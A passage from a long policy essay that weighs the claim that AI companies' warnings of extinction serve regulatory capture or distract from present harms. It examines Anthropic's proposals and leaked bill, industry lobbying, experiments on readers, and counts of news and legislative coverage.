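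Stories like these make it easy to allege capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss complained that scholars often inferred that an industry was behind a rule simply because the rule helped it. They wanted anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy had shifted away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They also described "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets the rules that bind it weakened, rather than benefiting from strict rules against newcomers as Stigler's airlines did.

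### Who makes the charge

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state bills that he said was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense. That reply covers start-ups that build apps on Claude, but not those that train their own models and compete with Anthropic. Sacks had not softened by September 2026, when he was blaming calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to the Los Angeles Times.

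Advocates of open-weight models have more specific grounds for worry. In November 2025 Yann LeCun said that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare politicians into regulating open models out of existence. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it could not obey an order to cut off access to a dangerous model. Anthropic could, because customers reach Claude through servers it controls. Free models also limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. A law that required every developer to be able to switch off its model would therefore remove a cheap competitor, even if the law didn't mention open models.

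Dossier's writer accuses the AI safety movement and Anthropic of wanting to install permanent gatekeepers, at the expense of independent developers and of auditors who reject their premises. In November 2026 Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's latest proposals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Amodei's proposals would almost certainly exempt Argil.

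The charge had some basis in May 2023, when Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. He said he did not want to hold back small companies or open-source projects, but a licence is the kind of barrier that Stigler described. In 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. OpenAI had many more competitors by then, so he would have had more reason to keep supporting licences if he had wanted them to shut out rivals.

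The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes makes a version of the charge that does not depend on legislation. He told the Associated Press that the leading companies can hold back smaller ones by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors, chipmakers and cloud providers, whose money and computing power then go to the leaders. This may well happen, but it would be very hard to tell apart from investors preferring the companies with the best models.

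### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Regulation can protect large companies because many of its costs are about the same for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a law requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, audits and lawyers. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $67 billion a year, so the law would cost it 0.03% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million a year would have to pay 40%, which would probably put it out of business.

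Now suppose the law exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier company | $67 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Growing competitor | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 40% | 0% |

With the exemption, the start-up has a small advantage over the frontier company. The growing competitor fares worst. If its profit margin is 10%, the law costs it a third of its profit, and it would have paid nothing if it had stayed a little smaller. An exemption therefore protects small companies much better than it protects a company that is becoming large.

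A rule can favour large companies even when they opposed it. Big American technology companies lobbied to weaken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, before it took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

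App makers suffered more. Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR eliminated about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have survived only by misusing personal data, so losing them was not entirely harmful. But the GDPR applies to companies of nearly every size, which is its biggest difference from what Anthropic has proposed for AI.

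### What Amodei and Anthropic have proposed

Anthropic had been asking for an exemption for small developers since at least 2025, when *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested covering only developers with around $100 million in revenue or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's much fuller plan of June 2026, the *Advanced AI Framework*, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. A company with $300 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have come under the 2025 proposal but not the 2026 one. Raising the threshold is the opposite of what a company would do if it were trying to burden smaller rivals.

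Three more proposals had appeared by the end of November: Amodei's September essay calling for pacing the frontier, the bill that Politico published, and a second essay on pacing.

| Proposal | Companies covered | Who evaluates | Who can block a model | State law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework, June | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | The company, then an outside evaluator | Several options, including an agency acting through the courts | Congress may override it only with a federal regime as strong as the framework, and only on the same subjects |
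| First pacing essay, September | Frontier companies | Outsiders embedded in the company | No authority named in its three steps | Not part of its three steps |
| Leaked bill, October | Frontier developers | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department asks | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |
| Second pacing essay, November | Frontier companies | Government or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Regulators | Federal law sets a minimum, and states may go further in many areas |

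#### The June framework

The June thresholds would probably cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. The companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release, with protection against political favouritism.

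These rules would give Anthropic some advantage over its peers. It already publishes safety frameworks, system cards (reports on what a new model can do and how the company tested it) and risk reports, so it would have to change little, while a less careful competitor would have to build a compliance department. This is a smaller advantage than shutting rivals out, and any company that adopts a safety practice early gains it if the practice becomes law. Anthropic also asked for channels through which large developers could report "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. These channels would help keep dangerous abilities from spreading and would also help Anthropic against companies that copy Claude.

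Anthropic left room to extend the rules, writing that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that lawmakers might eventually set a threshold based on what models can do. Under such a threshold, a small open-weight developer with a very capable model might lose its exemption. There is a good safety argument for this, since a small company's model could help someone make a biological weapon just as well as a large company's. But it would also make the fears of open-weight developers realistic.

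OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not stop a company from deploying a model. Anthropic therefore asked to be subject to a power that OpenAI, its main competitor, had left out.

#### The first pacing essay

In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit how fast they improve their models. He acknowledged that some such agreements would be legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally, and rightly, forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers end up paying more for less. The American Conservative had good reason to compare the plan to a cartel.

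A cartel makes money only if it keeps outsiders from taking its customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down together and nobody else did, companies just behind them would catch up. The three would gain from the agreement only if governments also restrained the other companies near the frontier. Amodei wants governments to impose embedded evaluators on other frontier companies, but in September he proposed no rules for the thousands of firms that are nowhere near the frontier.

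#### The leaked bill

The October bill would let the government halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and the bill would forbid every other federal agency to suspend a model. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the wording draws on California law. But California uses the same figures to define which dangers a company must plan for and report, while Anthropic's bill would use them to limit when a court may step in.

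The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who noticed that the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The bill would also override the main state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

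Hashim compares Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws, but it would license evaluators and let the government set standards for them. Anthropic's bill gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. Anthropic's bill had better provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

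Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was among the less critical experts. In comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and credited Anthropic with offering more than other frontier companies had. He also suggested that its weakest parts might have an innocent explanation, since someone who took safety seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers if they expected a president to abuse them against a company he disliked.

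Anthropic has reason to expect that. It had a dispute with the Pentagon, and in June the government had used export controls to make it withdraw two of its models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the restrictions lasted from 12 to 30 June. Mowshowitz, whose blog carried Bullock's comments, thinks Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against it more than the government failing to enforce rules against everyone. If he's right, the company put its own protection ahead of its stated mission, but it wasn't trying to shut anyone out, since the bill would have protected OpenAI, Google and Meta equally.

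Within days Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough".

#### The second pacing essay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law that reversed much of the bill. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them. Under these principles, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or a model's use inside the company that developed it. Companies would remain liable in the civil courts, and states could set stricter rules than Congress.

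He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. He says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the wait could use up most of a leader's advantage. If the law compared each new model with the best one anywhere, only the leader would have to wait, and its competitors could catch up. If it compared each new model with the same company's previous one, every company would have to wait, and the current ranking would tend to last. Anthropic would gain from the second version because it is near the top. It has also begun a voluntary 14-day wait, and a law would at least put its competitors under a similar restriction.

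Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Amodei had also written that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's work on replacing outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on that news, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. A believer in the capture charge could take the rise in Anthropic's shares as a sign that investors doubted Amodei was making a real sacrifice, but investors may have been reacting to the software news and not to the regulation.

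### Who would check the companies

All of these plans depend on outside evaluators, and critics doubt that those evaluators would be independent. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation organisation that has tested models with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

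Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. METR began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and both Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. METR has accepted free access to AI companies' models but has not taken payment for its evaluations, so it depends less on the companies' money than a normal auditor does. But its staff come from the same small community as many of the people they would be checking, and even a financially independent evaluator can find it awkward to call a former colleague reckless.

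Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But after the financial crisis of 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks. Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff every day would see far more than outsiders do, but they might also come to share the staff's views.

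In the June framework, Anthropic suggested several protections against this. Evaluators would disclose their funding and shareholdings, the industry would pay them through a common fund, and the government would rate them and randomly assign the best ones to companies. Most of this was missing from the bill. Under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and a company could choose and pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

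Licensing would help to prevent that, but someone would have to decide who deserves a licence. Stigler wrote about occupations that used licences to keep out competitors, and Dossier's writer fears that auditors who doubt that AI threatens humanity would be kept out in the same way. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers one way to limit the problem. Accredited private evaluators might assist, but the government would always be the backstop, and only the government would impose binding consequences. A biased evaluator could then mislead the government but could not itself keep a competitor off the market.

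### How the companies have lobbied

Most of the companies opposed the bills that lawmakers wrote in response to their warnings of extinction. If they had issued the warnings to obtain regulation, they should have supported the bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to have safety plans and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

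Anthropic took a position in between. It first asked for amendments that would drop a proposed new regulator and stop the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred. After lawmakers accepted some of its requests, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The bill would have been a stronger barrier to entry with the regulator left in. Anthropic's amendments made it milder for every large developer, including Anthropic, as the company's leaked bill would have done two years later.

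In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed certain federal or European commitments as complying with the state's rules. Calvin, whose group had co-sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of using a subpoena in the Musk lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters, which OpenAI denied.

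New York's RAISE Act put similar duties on large developers. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. He would have had little reason to say so if Anthropic wanted to hurt them. Anthropic later supported the law, and Amodei now lists it, with SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315, among the laws Anthropic helped pass.

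Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws, also divided the companies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. Amodei opposed a Senate plan to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years, arguing that the technology would change too fast (summarised in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). The Senate dropped the plan by 99 votes to 1.

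This makes the leaked bill harder to excuse. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Its October bill would have overridden state law with a weaker regime. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, pointed out that by Anthropic's own standard the bill should not have overridden any state law. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the industry has long wanted Congress to pre-empt state law, and that the draft that became the FRONTIER Act offered this in exchange for federal rules. Anthropic's draft would have given the industry the same benefit in exchange for weaker rules.

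Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of its lobbying has nothing to do with safety. In California, it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies favourable to data centres, which it needs to train larger models.

### Political money on both sides

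In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for light national regulation and against a patchwork of state laws, and it chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave as an individual, but his donation is still some evidence against the capture charge, because it helps pay for a campaign against the kind of laws that OpenAI's warnings are supposedly meant to produce. Meta set up its own political funds to support friendly candidates in the states.

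Anthropic funds the other side, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman, co-founded the wider Public First effort and also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose framework would give the government more power than Anthropic's bill did. Leicht expects far more money to follow, because many employees of frontier companies care about AI safety and are about to become very rich. He worries that the money will go to the few advocacy groups able to use it and will provoke a backlash. Donors who hold shares in Anthropic would have the same conflict of interest as Moskovitz, even if they are sincere.

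Industry money also backs the campaign against AI safety that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, used AI tools to help collect more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and some attacked METR. All nine became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts belonged to an overlapping network that included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, another industry-linked group, Innovation Council Action, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts.

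Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting these attacks, so his figures can't show how much of the backlash came from the industry. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who think talk of extinction is hype. Spontaneous anger could also explain a sudden rise after a famous resignation. Still, his evidence counts against the belief that the AI industry as a whole is behind the warnings, because some of its richest investors are paying to discredit them.

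### How much of the charge survives

The claim that Anthropic wants to regulate start-ups out of business does not fit its proposals, which exempt small companies, and the exemption has grown. The rules would not do much harm to Anthropic either. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and on this evidence these leaders haven't. A ban on superintelligence or a long pause might ruin an AI company, but Amodei calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. The rules he wants would slow Anthropic down and cost it some money, and a company could sincerely favour them and also be glad that it can afford them.

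Corrosive capture is a more serious accusation, and the leaked bill is the best evidence for it. Carpenter and Moss ask for a standard of the public interest, and Anthropic supplied one in June. The bill fell short of that standard in ways that suited the company, and Anthropic's representatives were promoting the bill in private. But Congress has not adopted it, so policy has not yet changed. Fear of an unpredictable president also explains the bill's weak enforcement powers about as well as greed does. It explains the unlicensed evaluators less well, because a hostile president could not use a lenient evaluator against Anthropic. Amodei's November essay corrected that fault on paper, but the essay is weaker evidence than whether the company's lobbyists now ask Congress for licensed evaluators and an effective power to block models.

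Amodei openly wants to hold back Chinese companies. His plans combine domestic rules with export controls on advanced chips, and in November he added limits on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused him of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first, and many American politicians who own no shares in Anthropic agree. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish many of the leading open-weight models, which compete with Claude at a much lower price. Chip controls would slow the development of those models whether or not Anthropic intended this.

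## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

A company that wants favourable regulation gains nothing until a law passes, but distraction would benefit it every day that journalists and regulators focus on something else. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander describes the distraction charge as a competition for newspaper space, in which each inch about extinction leaves one inch less for plagiarism and water use. The people who make the charge usually have graver harms in mind than these two.

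### The harms that critics call neglected

In June 2023, just after Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* quoted several critics. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the supposed apocalypse a "ghost story" that served to "hijack attention" in the debate over what regulation should address. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said it distracted people from problems they could start working on now. The article's examples included racist facial recognition, sexist recruiting software, financial scams and nonconsensual pornography. It added that these harms fall mainly on marginalised communities, which makes them easier to ignore than a catastrophe that would also hurt the privileged.

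The charge soon had respectable backing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British Parliament's upper chamber, the House of Lords, called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. But it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

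Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, revived the charge in September 2026 in an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times. She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The article also listed mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres as neglected subjects. Shoker thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing the future than any of these.

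That same month Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright lawsuits over AI, complained that extinction scenarios lead to no realistic policy. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) argued that American laws against malicious software already apply to AI companies, but that federal prosecutors won't enforce them. On this view, public debate about new laws to stop rogue AI also distracts from the failure to enforce existing ones.

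### Intention and effect

Critics often conflate the claim that companies talk about extinction in order to distract people with the claim that such talk distracts people whatever the companies intend. Only the first involves a plot. The Atlantic accepted that at least some signatories of the 2023 statement were sincere, but even a sincere warning can take up time that a committee might have spent discussing surveillance.

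Altman's behaviour in May 2023 gave critics some reason to suspect him of using talk of extinction as a deliberate distraction. Days after testifying to the Senate in favour of regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's new AI rules were too strict. After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave. He evidently preferred some rules to others, but this doesn't show that he raised the subject of extinction to avoid the rules he disliked.

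The companies' conduct in 2026 is harder to explain as deliberate distraction. Anthropic drew attention to surveillance and military AI, two of the subjects it is supposedly avoiding, when it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and went to court over it. Amodei's September essay also publicised the attack on Hugging Face, a hacking incident that had already happened. It was a competitor's incident, so he may have been happy to mention it, but Altman endorsed the essay anyway.

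### The experiments on readers

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, have run the most direct test of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting any data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

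Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ between groups in subject but not in style. Participants then answered questions about how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

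For the most part, people who had just read about extinction did not rate the immediate harms lower than the control group did. If the distraction charge were true of readers, their ratings should have been lower.

| What participants rated | Effect of the extinction headlines | After adjusting for the number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 in the first study, +0.25 in the third | Both significant |
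| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 in the first study, +0.12 in the third | Only the first significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 in the second study, +0.07 in the third | Neither significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 in the second study, +0.11 in the third | Neither significant |

The fall of 0.42 is the one result that supports the critics. It just missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. It did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. That study had no British participants, so it was not an exact replication, but a real effect of that size should have been at least partly detectable among 4,800 Americans.

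Participants were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In the third study, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them, even when they had just read about the end of humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a later message test with 1,063 respondents, reports that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the best. Talk of extinction would therefore have been a poor way for a company to draw attention away from lost jobs, at least before September 2026.

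These experiments measured concern, and people can be concerned about several things at once. Participants could rate both extinction and deepfakes highly, but editors with limited space and legislators with limited time have to choose between topics. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention still unknown. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

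### What newspapers covered

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the harms mentioned in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half the articles (50.6%) mentioned harms to society, mainly political deception and economic harms such as lost jobs. Another 32.9% mentioned legal harms and violations of rights, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. Extinction took up a small part of the coverage even though the period included the much-reported pause letter and extinction statement of 2023.

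Environmental harm received far less coverage, appearing in 1.9% of articles. Alexander's imaginary critic is right about water use in the sense that newspapers wrote about extinction nearly four times as often as about all of AI's environmental effects. The gap was widest in right-leaning outlets, where 9.1% of articles mentioned existential risk and 0.7% mentioned the environment, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% in left-leaning outlets. Politics probably expl

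 some of the difference between left- and right-leaning outlets, and would have shaped their environmental coverage even if no chief executive had mentioned extinction.

These figures are rough because the researchers sorted the articles with the language model GPT-4o, which put about 15% of the harms in a test sample into plainly wrong categories. They also had to leave out articles behind paywalls. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second count limited to six countries, used a broader category that combines extinction with ordinary malfunctions. This category appeared in 20% of American articles, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Within it, right-leaning outlets concentrated on catastrophe and left-leaning ones on faults such as chatbots with weak safeguards.

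Both counts end almost two years before Coxon resigned, and the share for extinction was surely much higher in September 2026. A higher share alone would not prove that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, because total AI coverage can grow. The Los Angeles Times reported Shoker's remarks about military AI in an article about the extinction warnings, so in her case the warnings gave a present harm some publicity it might not otherwise have had.

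### What lawmakers wrote about

Legislators' time is harder to measure, but their documents give some idea of their priorities. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers the reports of 18 state committees set up to study AI. Both papers use the same list of risks, so their results are easy to compare.

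| Risk | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Those with detailed measures | State reports that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 | 0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 61% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 44% |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 130 | 50 | 50% |
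| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 44% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 16% |

AI pursuing its own goals is the risk closest to what Hubinger and Coxon fear. It came up less than half as often as discrimination in Washington and never in the state committees. Dangerous capabilities came up more often, but that category includes weapons that people might build with AI, which would worry a legislator who had never thought about superintelligence.

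Some present harms were neglected. Only two federal documents in six years set out detailed measures on AI's environmental harm, and only seven did so on inequality and jobs. But talk of extinction can hardly be the reason, since the documents barely mentioned it. In the state reports, optimism about AI is a more likely cause. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and that on agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. Companies had plenty of opportunity to influence the committees. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. None of the 18 reports mentions a rogue AI, so if industry used its place on these committees to distract them, it did so with promises of growth and better public services.

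Shoker's example of military AI is harder to check in this way. National security appears in 415 of the federal documents, more than any other sector, but Hung and colleagues did not separate documents that restrict military AI from those that promote it. They also gave a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and used Anthropic's Claude to classify the documents.

Their documents end in January 2026, well before lawmakers began asking how much time was left. Mowshowitz wrote in October that politicians were now holding hearings on the dangers, which he credits to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Distraction is more plausible in this period than in any earlier one, because Congress has a fixed number of days and is finally spending some of them on extinction. To show it, someone would have to find that Congress held hearings on surveillance, bias or data centres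 less often after September than before.

### Where the two concerns help each other and where they compete

The LessWrong post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* cites the Zurich experiments to argue that people who fear one danger from AI tend to fear others too. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms support many of the same policies. Both groups blame competitive pressure and a lack of accountability, and both doubt that companies will regulate themselves.

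The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which took years to negotiate, shows how one law can address both present harms and the risk of extinction. It requires safeguards such as human oversight for AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, where the main fear is discrimination. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the accompanying code of practice takes to include loss of control. Alexander's two examples get some attention too. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must document how much energy their models use, though not how much water.

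Enforcing old laws could have a similar effect. If prosecutors used the hacking laws that Butterick mentions against a company whose agents had broken into someone else's computers, they would address a present harm. They would also give every frontier company a reason to control its agents more tightly, which is what people who fear extinction want.

Money and staff are harder to share than attention. Bristow and colleagues describe complaints that existential risk has drawn funding, students and influential government posts away from work on present harms, though the other side disputes that this imbalance exists. Britain's AI Safety Institute is a clear case of competition. The government founded it in 2023, when fear of catastrophe was prominent. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute kept studying how people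 might lose control of AI, but researchers who wanted to test hiring software for discrimination lost a possible employer. The government's new priorities also included fraud and child sexual abuse, however, so bias lost priority to other present harms as well.

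## If the leaders are sincere, does that answer the critics?

Alexander wrote his essay against people who think the company leaders are pretending to be afraid. But many of the companies' critics accept that Amodei or Altman may be afraid. They object to how well the fear suits the men's businesses, or to what they do about it.

### Three hypotheses

A leader's warnings might be a pretext that he made up because it was useful. He might have a disinterested fear, meaning that he is sincerely afraid and his company's interests don't affect what he believes or proposes. Or he might have mixed motives, meaning that he is sincerely afraid, but his interests helped convince him or he uses his fear in ways that suit the company.

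Alexander's best evidence, the leaders' early statements, counts heavily against the idea that their fear is a pretext. It does much less to distinguish disinterested fear from mixed motives, as an example with invented numbers shows. A suspicious reader might start with a 60% chance of a pretext, a 10% chance of disinterested fear and a 30% chance of mixed motives, then learn that the leader gave the same warning years before he had a company. Someone who later invented the fear for business reasons would hardly ever have given that early warning, so its chance under a pretext might be 2%. Under disinterested fear it might be 50%, because a sincerely worried person might well have given the warning, though many worried people never write anything down. Under mixed motives it should be a little lower, say 40%, because some people in that group became afraid only after they had a stake.

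Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of an early warning, and dividing by the total of 18.2%, gives the reader's new probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of an early warning | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretext | 60% | 2% | 1.2% | 7% |
| Disinterested fear | 10% | 50% | 5% | 27% |
| Mixed motives | 30% | 40% | 12% | 66% |

The pretext goes from the most likely explanation to an unlikely one. But mixed motives were three times as likely as disinterested fear before the reader learned of the early warning, and they are still 2.4 times as likely afterwards. A second early warning would make the pretext even less likely and again change the ratio between the other two only slightly. The example overstates the evidence for Amodei's sincerity, because his earliest recorded remarks were mostly doubts about the danger. It fits Altman's blog posts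 better.

### How an interest can produce a sincere belief

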